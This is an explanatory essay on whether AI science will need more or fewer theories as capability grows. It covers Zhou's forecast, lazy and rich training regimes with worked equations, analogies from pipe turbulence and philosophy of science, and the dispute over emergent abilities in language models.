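# Would more capable AI need more theories or fewer?

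## The forecast that capable AI will need many theories

The science of artificial intelligence (AI) currently consists of many partial theories. Learning theorists prove bounds on how well a model will do on new examples. Other researchers fit curves that relate a model's performance to its size, and still others look for the mechanisms inside individual models. No theory covers all of this, and researchers disagree about whether one ever will. A narrower question is whether scientists will need more theories or fewer to explain AI systems as those systems become more capable.

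Yufa Zhou, who began a doctorate in computer science at Duke University in August 2025, expects the number of theories to rise at first. In his essay *AI Theory*, dated 18 August 2025, he wrote, "Advances toward AGI will likely accelerate this pluralism before they reduce it." AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of the mental work people do, and "this pluralism" is the existing patchwork of theories. Zhou expects new regimes to open as capabilities expand, and each will need new local theories. A regime is a range of conditions in which the same few variables and the same approximate law govern a system's behaviour. A local theory predicts well inside one regime, and nobody expects it to hold outside.

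He names three such regimes without defining them. Long-horizon planning means carrying out tasks with many interdependent steps. "Tool economies" presumably means settings where models call on, and perhaps pay for, software tools and services. Social learning usually means acquiring behaviour or knowledge from other agents or their products instead of from one's own trials.

The word "before" makes this a claim about order. Zhou expects theories to multiply while capability grows. He writes that they might converge much later, if at all, and that a unifying theory may follow only once AGI exists, much as aeronautics became systematic after people were already flying. A unification decades from now would therefore not refute him. Today's patchwork of theories doesn't confirm the forecast either, because it already existed when he wrote, and he predicted that it would grow. A long rise in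 capability would count against him if the existing theories, or a smaller number of them, kept predicting what the systems do throughout.

On his home page, Zhou summarizes the same essay as a prediction that AI will not converge to a single unifying theory, without mentioning the order. The essay's version is more careful and easier to test, but he still labels it a personal prediction. He supports it with general reasons and analogies from other sciences, and gives no date or number of theories.

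The opposing view is that a few general principles should describe all the most capable systems, because competence forces them into a common structure. Any agent that does well on a wide enough range of tasks must somehow keep track of its surroundings and predict the results of its actions. Theorists have proved results of this kind, which they call selection theorems. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue on different grounds, in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, that a mathematical theory of how neural networks learn is already emerging.

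### From training to agents

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. A picture or a stretch of text enters as a list of numbers, passes through layers of simple operations, and comes out as an answer. Simon and colleagues set out four ingredients of training. The architecture is the function itself, $f(x;\theta)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ stands for all the weights. The data are a set of examples. The objective $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, also called the loss, is a single number for how badly the network does on those examples. The learning rule changes the weights to bring that number down, and its basic form is gradient descent:

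$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ gives, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The rule moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate $\eta$ scales the step. Suppose that raising one weight by 0.01 raises the loss by 0.002. The gradient for that weight is then 0.2, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the rule lowers the weight by 0.02. Training repeats this update many times for all the weights at once. Researchers can record every quantity in the process. According to Simon and colleagues, the obstacle to a theory is complexity, because the ingredients interact nonlinearly and in a huge number of dimensions.

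A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a text. In the first stage, called pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts. The journalist George Musser interviewed Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, in September 2026 for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Agüera y Arcas argues that next-word prediction is a special task because doing it well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. He thinks this is why language models can do things that nobody trained them to do directly.

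Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model produces outputs, and the training process rewards the good ones and penalises the bad. The reward may reflect what people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, whether a checker finds the answer correct. Because the model now learns from its own attempts, its training data come to depend on its behaviour, and it can pick up methods that were not in any example. Developers have used such training to produce reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

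A model on its own turns an input into an output and stops. To make an agent, developers surround the model with software, called the harness (or scaffolding), that supplies tools such as a web browser, a place to run code, and a memory. The model chooses an action, the harness carries it out and feeds back the result, and this loop repeats until the model reaches the goal or stops without reaching it. An agent repairing a program might read the code, run the tests, see one fail, edit a line and run the tests again. If it misreads something early on, that can make all the later steps wrong. Some agents can also call on other AI systems, whose behavior then affects the results the agent gets back.

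None of these surroundings appears in the equation above. A scientist could know a model's architecture, data, objective and learning rule exactly and still not know which websites, tools or other agents it will meet. The planning and tool use that Zhou names appear mainly at this stage. Social learning also happens during training, because developers train some models on the outputs of stronger ones, a practice called distillation. Zhou's forecast and the opposing view differ on whether these additions bring new laws or only new inputs to the old ones.

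### AGI-level capability

AGI-level capability is the ability to do most cognitive work at the level of a skilled human, whatever the system's design. Defining it without regard to design is common. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) also judge a system by what it accomplishes rather than how. They trace the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, one of their co-authors, coined it independently in 2001.

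Definitions differ on which humans to compare AI with, so a system could meet one standard and fail another. An earlier Google DeepMind scheme, summarised in the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), rates a system "Competent" when it reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures them with the kinds of test psychologists give to people. Burnell and colleagues would compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, using ten faculties that include memory, reasoning and social cognition.

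*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes that possibility its central complaint. Its example is the 2023 dispute over a research team's report of "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. The two sides largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

The dispute resumed in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI was here, and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said it had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. No test is generally accepted. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, still expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

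The dispute over when AGI arrives affects only part of the forecast. Zhou wrote of advances toward AGI, so one can ask whether theories multiplied as capability rose, even without agreeing on when AGI arrived. Testing his further suggestion, that unification may come only after AGI arrives, does require a date, and Brockman and Hassabis would choose dates about two years or more apart.

### Method, system and theory

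Three questions about unity in AI are easy to confuse. One is whether a single way of building AI can produce capable systems of every kind. Much of the evidence suggests it can. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, underlies language models, image generators, robot controllers and predictors of protein structure, all of which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists as general-purpose AI. But systems built the same way may still need different theories to explain them. Zhou draws a comparison with biology, where evolution produced every living thing but genetics and ecology remain distinct frameworks.

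Whether a single system can do everything is a separate question. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that even humans are not general in any strict sense, and it favours specialised AI. Public claims about one system often credit it with another system's results. Within days of the Astra announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, an unreleased internal model had found the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. The AGI Society therefore warns against crediting Astra alone with the work of several systems.

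The forecast is about whether one body of principles can explain how capable systems behave. Answering the other two questions does not settle this. One theory may cover many specialized systems, as the same aerodynamics covers gliders and airliners. A single all-purpose system may also need several theories, just as physiologists, psychologists and economists study a human being with different concepts. If OpenAI or Google built a single model that could do all office work, Zhou's forecast would be no more or less likely to be right.

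Jamie Simon, a committed advocate of general theory, still wants researchers to study deep learning at every level of abstraction. In an interview that the AI company Imbue published alongside his paper, he said that explaining cognition from quantum physics alone is very difficult, while explaining why neurons fire without atomic physics is impossible. Zhou could agree with all of that. A strong general theory at one level of detail is compatible with other theories at other levels, so counting theories would not settle the disagreement between Zhou and his opponents.

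### Who would act differently

The answer affects what researchers should choose to study. If new regimes keep appearing, a young scientist does well to study tool-using agents or groups of agents on their own terms, and to found a small field with its own concepts and benchmarks. Zhou counts that freedom as one advantage of fragmentation. But if competence forces a common structure, much of this work will turn out to be a special case of something simpler, and work on general principles will last longer. Even a doctoral student who expects eventual unification might reasonably choose a local theory, because unification may not come within the five years they have to work.

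Evaluators, who test AI systems for dangerous or useful abilities, have to decide whether a result on today's system will hold for the next. In the Imbue interview, Simon discusses a related problem, how to carry training settings over from small networks to large ones. He compares it to testing a scale model of a bridge, which is informative only if the engineers know how stress, strain and fracture change with size. Evaluators have to account for changes in both size and circumstances, such as longer tasks, more tools and other agents. If the new circumstances amount to a new regime, a test that a chatbot passed may be a poor guide to how the same model behaves when it works for days as an agent. A general principle would let evaluators correct for the difference.

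The circumstances of a test can greatly affect a model's score. The AGI Society reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must explore unfamiliar environments and infer the goal, Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Burnell and colleagues accept this and recommend testing the whole system, including its tools, although the intelligence that evaluators credit to a model then depends on its harness.

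The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a wider "evaluation gap", in which performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. We would expect such a gap if deployment were a regime of its own, but it is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the report attributes much of the gap to outdated or narrow tests and to models having trained on the questions. Better tests might close a good part of it without any new theory.

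## What makes a regime distinct and a theory separate

To decide whether deployment is its own regime, we need a stricter definition than "a range of conditions". Anyone who claims to have found a regime should name the quantity they want to predict, the variables that set the conditions, an approximate law connecting them, and the largest error they will accept. The regime is the range of those variables over which the law's error stays below that limit, so it shrinks if researchers demand more accuracy.

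The standard example comes from pipes. In smooth, layered (laminar) flow, doubling the speed of the water takes twice the pressure. In turbulent flow, where the water swirls and mixes, it takes between three and four times the pressure, depending partly on how rough the wall is. A single number, the Reynolds number, largely determines which law applies:

$$\mathrm{Re} = \frac{uD}{\nu}$$

Here $u$ is the average speed, $D$ is the pipe's diameter, and $\nu$ is the fluid's viscosity divided by its density. Water moving at 10 centimetres a second through a pipe 2 centimetres wide has a Reynolds number of about 2,000. Turbulence in a pipe can last indefinitely above about 2,040, according to *Self-Replication of Turbulent Puffs* (2025). An oil a hundred times as viscous would have to flow a hundred times as fast through the same pipe to reach that threshold. Laminar and turbulent flow both obey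 the Navier–Stokes equations, so a new regime can arise without a new fundamental law.

Simon and colleagues compare the Reynolds number with the settings that engineers choose before training a network, such as the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples the network sees before each update). Doubling both and halving the number of updates often leaves the course of training nearly unchanged, so for many purposes the ratio of learning rate to batch size can replace the two separate settings.

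Two domains, or subject matters, such as chess and contract law, belong to the same regime if the same law relates training to skill in both. A single domain can also contain several regimes, just as water can flow smoothly or turbulently. People often use "regime" to mean a domain or a level of description, but changing how a network is described does not change its regime. The regime is the same whether a researcher describes the network by its answers or by its circuits, the groups of weights that carry out particular steps.

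A system can gain a capability, such as translating a contract, without any change in the law that governs the system. In *AI Theory*, Zhou calls each local theory "valid in its operating region", which is close to the definition of a regime used here. But his three examples, long-horizon planning, tool economies and social learning, do not yet meet our definition. Each would qualify if someone named a variable, such as task length, and showed that a new law takes over as that variable grows.

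### Two laws from one equation

The smallest neural network with two regimes has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and its output is their product, $w = ab$. Suppose the correct output is 1 and the loss is $(w-1)^2/2$. Suppose also that training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Each weight then changes at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss, and the product rule gives the change in the output:

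$$\frac{da}{dt} = (1-w)\,b, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = (1-w)\,a, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = (a^2+b^2)(1-w)$$

The network learns faster when its weights are larger, and its weights change as it learns.

Start with small weights, $a = b = 0.1$, so that the output is 0.01. The weights stay equal, $a^2+b^2$ is the same as $2w$, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = 2w(1-w)$$

The solution is an S-curve. The output hardly moves at first because both weights are tiny, then speeds up as they grow and slows near the target of 1. It gets halfway there after about 2.3 units of time. By the end each weight has grown tenfold. A tester who checked only whether the output had passed 0.9 would record failure for 3.4 units of time and then sudden success, although the network followed one law throughout.

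Now start with $a = b = 10$. The product is 100, so subtract 100 from the output to make it start at zero, and call the result $f$. The sum $a^2+b^2$ begins at 200 and ends at 202, which is so small a change that we can treat it as constant:

$$\frac{df}{dt} \approx 200\,(1-f), \qquad f \approx 1 - e^{-200t}$$

On this curve, the output moves fastest at the beginning and closes the gap to the target exponentially, getting halfway in about 0.0035 units of time. The product only has to rise from 100 to 101, so each weight grows by half a percent, from 10 to about 10.05.

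Both laws are approximations to one equation. Write $s$ for the starting product and subtract it from the output in every case. Then

$$\frac{df}{dt} = 2(s+f)(1-f)$$

When $s$ is much larger than 1, adding $f$ to it makes little difference, and the exponential law follows. When $s$ is much smaller than 1, $f$ soon outweighs it, and the S-curve follows. (Subtracting 0.01 in the first example changes the half-way time by less than 1%.) The table compares the exact half-way time with the one predicted by the exponential law at a rate of $2s$.

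| Starting product $s$ | Exact half-way time | Exponential law's prediction | Growth of each weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.29 | 34.7 | 10-fold |
| 0.1 | 1.13 | 3.47 | 3.3-fold |
| 1 | 0.275 | 0.347 | 41% |
| 10 | 0.0337 | 0.0347 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.00346 | 0.00347 | 0.5% |

A researcher who accepts a 10% error in the half-way time can use the exponential law down to a starting product of about 2.7, while one who accepts only 1% can use it only down to about 28. Nothing in the network changes at either value. A qualitative change does occur at exactly $s = 1$. Below it, the output speeds up before it slows down, and above it, the output slows from the start.

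### Lazy and rich learning in larger networks

Theorists call the exponential case the lazy regime, because the weights hardly move, and the S-curve case the rich regime. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) shows that training is guaranteed to be lazy when a certain ratio is far below 1. The ratio is the starting distance from the target times the rate at which the network's slopes change as its weights move, divided by the square of the slopes. For the two-weight network it equals $1/(2s)$, which is 0.005 for the large start and 50 for the small one. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a value of 50 does not by itself prove that a network is in the rich regime.

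The regime affects what a large network can learn. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment by Chizat's team in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learned to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the weights grew and turned until they aligned with the three neurons. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights barely moved even though the loss fell, so the lazy network fitted the examples without learning the structure behind them. Chizat and colleagues found that image-recognition networks also got worse as they became lazier, until they did no better than some classical linear methods. The same system can be in different regimes at different stages of training. According to Simon and colleagues, recent evidence suggests that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished language model, is nearly lazy.

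Researchers at first linked lazy training to width, the number of neurons in a layer, because theorists had derived it for infinitely wide networks. But Chizat's team showed that the scale of the model's output was responsible, and that almost any model can be lazy if its output starts near zero and is then multiplied by a large enough number. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out the transition in detail for a family of simple linear networks.

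*Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) solves a slightly larger version of the two-weight network and shows that the balance between its layers matters as well as scale. Its equation also applies to the example above. With $a = 10$ and $b = 0.001$, the output starts at 0.01, as it does when both weights are 0.1. But $a^2+b^2$ is 100 instead of 0.02, and the output gets halfway to the target more than 300 times sooner, along an exponential curve. The paper also finds that rapid rich learning requires balanced layers in networks without nonlinear steps. In nonlinear networks it can be faster when the layers are unbalanced so that the earlier ones learn first, so advice based on the linear result would be wrong there.

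Whether the line between lazy and rich training is sharp depends on the size of the network. As networks grow infinitely wide, theorists have to choose how fast to shrink the last layer's contribution. Dividing it by the square root of the width produces lazy training, and dividing it by the width itself produces rich training. Simon and colleagues report that every rule for scaling the settings with width leads to one of these two limits, unless training explodes or becomes trivial. *Phase Diagram of Initial Condensation for Two-layer Neural Networks* (2023) classifies training more finely, by how much the input weights change as width increases, and places a critical regime between the two. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, treats lazy and rich training as the two ends of a continuous scale of "richness". Real networks are finite, so most probably lie between the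 ends, and "lazy" and "rich" describe them only approximately.

### Senses of a separate theory

An article in Communications of the ACM uses the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*'s definition of a scientific theory, in which one theory covers a family of empirical laws. By that definition, the lazy and rich laws belong to a single theory, because both follow from the same equation. Other cases are harder. People who call two theories separate may mean that no one could derive one from the other even in principle, that no one can do so in practice, or only that it is more convenient to work with both.

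The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *Special Sciences* (1974) that a theory can be separate from physics in principle. His example was Gresham's law, the economic rule that bad money drives out good. Fodor accepted that every payment is a physical event. But the things that serve as money, such as coins, shells, paper and signatures on cheques, have nothing physical in common, so no physical law corresponds to Gresham's, and a complete physics would still leave out economics. Similarly, a law of planning might hold for a language model, a chess program and a person, although they plan by entirely different mechanisms.

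Jaegwon Kim replied in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992) with the example of jade. "Jade" names two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and a geologist learns nothing about one by testing samples of the other. Kim argued that if the things that serve as money had nothing in common, we would have no reason to expect one law to hold for all of them. He preferred to explain such a kind with a separate reduction for each physical makeup. His reply defends reduction but does not lead to fewer theories. If planning were like jade, language models and chess programs would each need their own theory of it.

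Nancy Cartwright went further than Fodor, arguing in *The Dappled World* (1999) that even the laws of physics may hold only in the shielded arrangements where physicists have tested them, such as laboratories and the solar system. Science would then be a patchwork of laws, none of them universal. She borrowed the example of a banknote blowing about in a city square, whose path no one can calculate from mechanics. Defenders of universal laws, including Carl Hoefer in *For Fundamentalism* (2003), reply that failing to calculate the path doesn't show that the laws fail. The air in the square is made of the same kinds of molecules as the air in a wind tunnel, and a physicist who measured the gusts better could predict more of the banknote's path.

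Cartwright's argument applies less to AI than to the banknote, at least inside the computer. Engineers wrote the rules by which a network computes, and those rules hold outside the laboratory too. But the websites and people an agent deals with are as hard to shield from outside influences as the square. None of this affects Fodor's argument, which doesn't depend on there being anything physics fails to cover.

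The physicist Philip Anderson's *More Is Different* (1972) is usually read as a case for separation in practice. He accepted that all matter obeys the same basic laws but denied that scientists could reconstruct the world from them. An ammonia molecule is a small pyramid that turns inside out about 30 billion times a second, so on average it points in no particular direction. A sugar molecule obeys the same quantum mechanics but is too large to flip in any time that matters, so it stays left-handed or right-handed. Chemists therefore need the concept of handedness, even though the basic equations treat left and right alike. Anderson thought that each increase in size and complexity could require new concepts like this.

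Jeremy Butterfield answered him in *Less Is Different* (2011). He argued that physicists can often derive the new behaviour by letting the number of parts go to infinity, and that large finite systems already come close to the result. The lazy regime is a good example. Theorists took the ordinary equations of training, made the network infinitely wide, and found to their surprise that the weights barely moved. They derived this new behaviour from the old equations, but one such success does not show that the same method will work for agents with tools and long memories.

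Some theories are separate only for convenience. The exponential law for the two-weight network takes one line to derive, but it is still easier to use than the full equation. If such shortcuts count as theories, the number of theories will keep growing however AI develops. *AI Theory* makes the similar point that practical formulas would stay in use even after someone discovered a grand unified theory.

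Zhou also lists three discoveries that would prove him wrong: a single law of training that holds for every optimizer, dataset and architecture; a quantity that predicts the behaviour of language models, image generators and agents alike, with tight error bounds; and a principle of evaluation that combines alignment, reasoning and efficiency. This sets the bar very high, because scientists could find none of these and still explain capable AI with five theories instead of fifty. Separation in practice is the most useful sense for the forecast. If theories are separate only for convenience, the claim that they will multiply is almost impossible to refute. Separation in principle is hard to establish and would give a working scientist little guidance.

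### Three tests

Separation in practice can be tested. Three questions help to decide whether a proposed regime needs its own theory:

- The prediction test: does a law that researchers fitted in the old regime predict what happens in the new one?
- The variable test: does the new regime depend on a variable that the old law left out?
- The boundary test: does a wider theory predict where the old law stops working?

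A law may fail the prediction test simply because one of its constants has changed, so researchers should check whether refitting the constants makes its predictions accurate. Refitting does not work for the two-weight network. An exponential law with its rate set by the small starting weights puts the half-way point about 15 times too late, and no other rate will turn an exponential into an S-curve.

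A new variable is weaker evidence of a new theory, because it may have been there all along at a constant value. The balance between the layers, for example, was constant while the two weights were equal. Kunin's equation includes that balance and still covers both regimes.

Passing the boundary test is the strongest reason to treat two regimes as parts of one theory, because a theory that predicts where the lazy law will fail already covers both sides of the boundary. Simon and colleagues want their own theory to meet this standard. They write that physicists teach the limits of each branch of physics along with its laws so that people can use the laws reliably.

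Pipe flow is hard to classify. The laminar law fails in turbulent flow, where wall roughness becomes important, so the first two tests point to separate theories. For the third, physicists usually look for the point at which tiny disturbances in a smooth flow begin to grow, but they have found no such point in a pipe. *Transition to turbulence in shear flows* (Eckhardt, 2018) reports that experimenters have kept pipe flow laminar up to Reynolds numbers of order 100,000. In theory, laminar flow should withstand tiny disturbances up to at least 10 million, according to *Self-Replication of Turbulent Puffs*.

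Researchers arrived at the figure of 2,040 by studying puffs, short patches of turbulence that travel down the pipe. A puff may die out or split to produce another. Eckhardt gives formulas that researchers fitted to the average time before each event. By those formulas, a puff lasts more than 3,000 times as long at a Reynolds number of 2,040 as at 1,900, while the average time before it splits gets shorter. The two times are equal at about 2,040. Below that figure, puffs die out faster than they multiply, and the turbulence eventually disappears. The process resembles directed percolation, a model from statistical physics in which active cells may become inactive or activate their neighbours.

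The Navier–Stokes equations govern all flow in a pipe, so one theory is enough in principle, but in practice there are at least three: those equations with the laminar law that follows from them, the measured friction of turbulent flow, and the statistics of puffs. Someone counting for convenience could add more, since turbulent patches begin to spread weakly at a Reynolds number of about 2,250 and strongly at about 2,900.

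The count can also fall. Gradient flow assumes infinitely small steps, but real training takes finite ones. Suppose the two-weight network starts with both weights at 10 and trains with a learning rate of 0.1. The first step takes both weights to 11, which overshoots the target. The next takes them to −11, and they alternate between 11 and −11 forever. The same learning rate works well when the weights start at 0.1. The outcomes differ because steps become unstable where the curvature of the loss exceeds $2/\eta$ for a learning rate $\eta$, which is 20 here. Near the target, the curvature is 2 for the network that started small and 202 for the one that started large.

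Simon and colleagues describe experiments with large networks in which the curvature rises during training until it reaches about $2/\eta$ and then stays there, a condition researchers call the edge of stability. The simple theory of curved surfaces predicts that boundary correctly, but it also predicts that the steps will then grow without limit, which they do not. When researchers described this pattern in 2021, they had a theory for the approach to the edge but no good one for what happened there. Others later explained the stability by accounting for how the curvature changes from place to place. By 2025 theorists could follow the whole course of training with gradient flow plus a penalty on curvature. Their account covers several optimizers, but only when every step uses all the training examples. Large models learn from small random batches, and comparable theories exist only for special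 cases of this.

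## The argument that greater capability opens new regimes

Zhou states his forecast in two sentences and leaves out most of the steps behind it. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. More capable systems operate in a wider range of situations.
2. Some of those situations bring in new variables and bottlenecks.
3. Existing theories do not predict how systems behave there.
4. No unifying theory will arrive soon enough to cover the new cases.

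Anyone who accepts all four should expect researchers to add local theories faster than they merge them.

### A wider range of situations

People give a system harder jobs once it can do the easy ones. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes an early case involving chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. On mathematical word problems, this beat ordinary prompting only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters (weights), so researchers had little reason to study how models reason in writing until models that large existed.

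Greater capability can also make existing situations disappear. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt gives an example in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (January 2022). Machine translation once depended on phrase-based systems with hand-coded features. Neural networks that learned their own features replaced them, and developers later got good translations just by fine-tuning a general language model. Steinhardt writes that this made most of the phrase-based work obsolete, and that the same happened in many other language tasks. A forecast of the total number of theories has to subtract those that fall out of use, but Zhou mentions only additions.

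Zhou could reply that translation lost some engineering methods, while scientists gained the new puzzle of how a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. That is partly right, but the phrase-based systems also came with a statistical theory of how words and phrases in two languages correspond, and hardly anyone needs that theory to explain a current translator. So the premise is sound, but it does not settle whether the total number of theories needed goes up.

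### Emergent abilities and new variables

One of Zhou's three reasons for doubting unification is that AI systems differ so much. In *AI Theory* he writes that language models, image generators and tool-using agents behave differently because they have different bottlenecks. But gliders and airliners also have different bottlenecks, and the same aerodynamics covers both. Better evidence would be one kind of system that began to follow a new law as it grew, and "emergent abilities" looked like a case of this.

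Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply. On Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that its design was the reason, but Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and no major change of design.

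Steinhardt argued that such surprises were becoming more frequent. He counted four: cheap storage made learning from data practical around 1995, cheap computing did the same for deep networks around 2015, prompting appeared in 2020, and "grokking" appeared in 2021. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and, long afterwards, suddenly starts getting new examples right. He conceded that his list probably suffers from selection bias. The first two entries are also changes in what researchers could afford rather than in the law that a system follows.

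Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that an answer has $L$ digits, that the model gets each one right with probability $p$, and that its errors are independent. If only a perfect answer counts, then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L, \qquad p = e^{-\text{loss}}$$

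Suppose also that the loss per digit halves each time the model becomes ten times larger. For a five-digit answer this gives:

| Model size | Loss per digit | Each digit right | All five right | Average wrong digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

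On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero and the next would get about two right. Both would look incapable, although the second makes far fewer mistakes.

Schaeffer's team found this pattern in real models. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with size, and when they added more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing scores. The team also made abilities "emerge" in image networks by choosing a harsh enough score.

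To predict which jobs a future model can do, a forecaster has to know not only the model's loss but also how many correct steps in a row each job needs and whether one error spoils the rest. *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, therefore concludes too quickly that AGI will be foreseeable.

Later experiments suggest that some of the jumps are real. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object that counting wrong digits is a poor measure of arithmetic. An answer of 2,724 instead of 9,724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. They also describe work by Gu and colleagues, who trained models on a mixture of web text and invented biographies. The models' knowledge of the biographies changed sharply with model size even when the researchers measured it by loss,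 which gives partial credit.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, also found jumps in performance that remained when they used a continuous metric. On some tasks, their models performed at chance until pre-training loss fell below a threshold. But models of different sizes performed similarly at the same loss, provided they shared the same training data and architecture. This result supports Zhou's argument in that there is a threshold, but weakens it in that the threshold is in training loss, which researchers were already measuring.

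Other results seem to conflict. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed two public collections of 1,186 and 4,569 models and found no sharp jump on any of twelve benchmarks. Pooling so many model families could blur jumps that happen at a different size in each. Zhao and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that fits more of the evidence. They trained at least 200 small networks at each size, from different random starting weights. Near the size where an ability appeared, the networks fell into two distinct groups, those that had learned the task and those that had not, and the chance of learning it rose smoothly with size. A researcher who trains only one network at each size may therefore see either a sudden jump or a gradual improvement, depending on chance.

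Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined the attention patterns inside language models. Attention determines which earlier words a model draws on when it predicts the next one. The researchers studied models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size, and tested whether they could repeat a sequence. All the runs at the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some of the smaller ones never did. The ability appeared abruptly, at a different moment in each run, just as the model acquired the right attention patterns. When the researchers copied those patterns into a version of the model saved shortly before the jump, that version recovered most of the later performance.

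Researchers still disagree about how sudden these changes are (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026), but suddenness is a poor test of Zhou's argument. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) point out that emergence in physics means that a new and simpler description works, as when fluid dynamics predicts the flow of water without tracking its molecules. The new description need not arrive suddenly. The two-weight network seemed to succeed all at once while following a single law, whereas lazy training changes gradually into rich training.

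By this standard, there is some evidence for new variables, but it is narrow. In artificial tasks, Baherwani's team found that the length of the context and how few of its items are relevant can determine whether a model solves a task completely or makes no progress. A curve relating loss to model size includes neither variable. But when the researchers guided a model's attention towards the right pattern, it learned smoothly and almost at once, so a wider theory of how networks find such patterns might explain both the failures and the successes. Berti and colleagues say that researchers have not yet tested most of the 137 emergent abilities in Wei's catalogue for an internal mechanism of this kind.

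### Where existing theories stop predicting

Another of Zhou's reasons is that methods for describing small models often lose their force on very large ones. His example is the VC bound, a classical guarantee about how well a trained model will do on new examples. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

$$\text{error on new examples} \lesssim \text{error in training} + \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$, the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that the model could label in every possible way. With a million examples and a $d$ of 10,000, the last term is 0.1, so a model that makes no errors in training should have an error rate of at most about 10% on new examples. With a $d$ of 100 million, the last term is 10, which puts the limit at 1,000%. This is uninformative, because no error rate can exceed 100%.

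Theories used outside their range have misled good scientists. In 1992 Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat argued on statistical grounds that the neural networks of their day were largely inadequate for hard perception problems, and that people would have to design the important properties by hand. The computer scientist Boaz Barak writes in *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* that the three turned out to be completely wrong.

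Barak thinks the failure is fundamental. In classical statistics, halving the error takes about four times as much data, and mixing in unrelated data can do harm. Large networks that learn from raw text or images usually benefit from more varied data, and they sometimes gain new abilities. Barak compares training them to teaching a student, even though the equations and code look just like those for fitting a curve. He notes that physicists often need a different theory when scale changes by several orders of magnitude, and he believes the same is true of deep learning. He strongly suspects that no full theory of deep learning exists.

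Some laws do carry over from small systems to large ones. Wei and colleagues mention loss curves that hold across more than seven orders of magnitude, and Simon and colleagues describe how engineers find a good learning rate on a narrow network and reuse it on a very wide one. But these laws predict loss and training settings, and they can fail to predict the abilities that users care about. Berti and colleagues cite a study by Elhady and others in which two models predicted text equally well but differed dramatically in what they could do.

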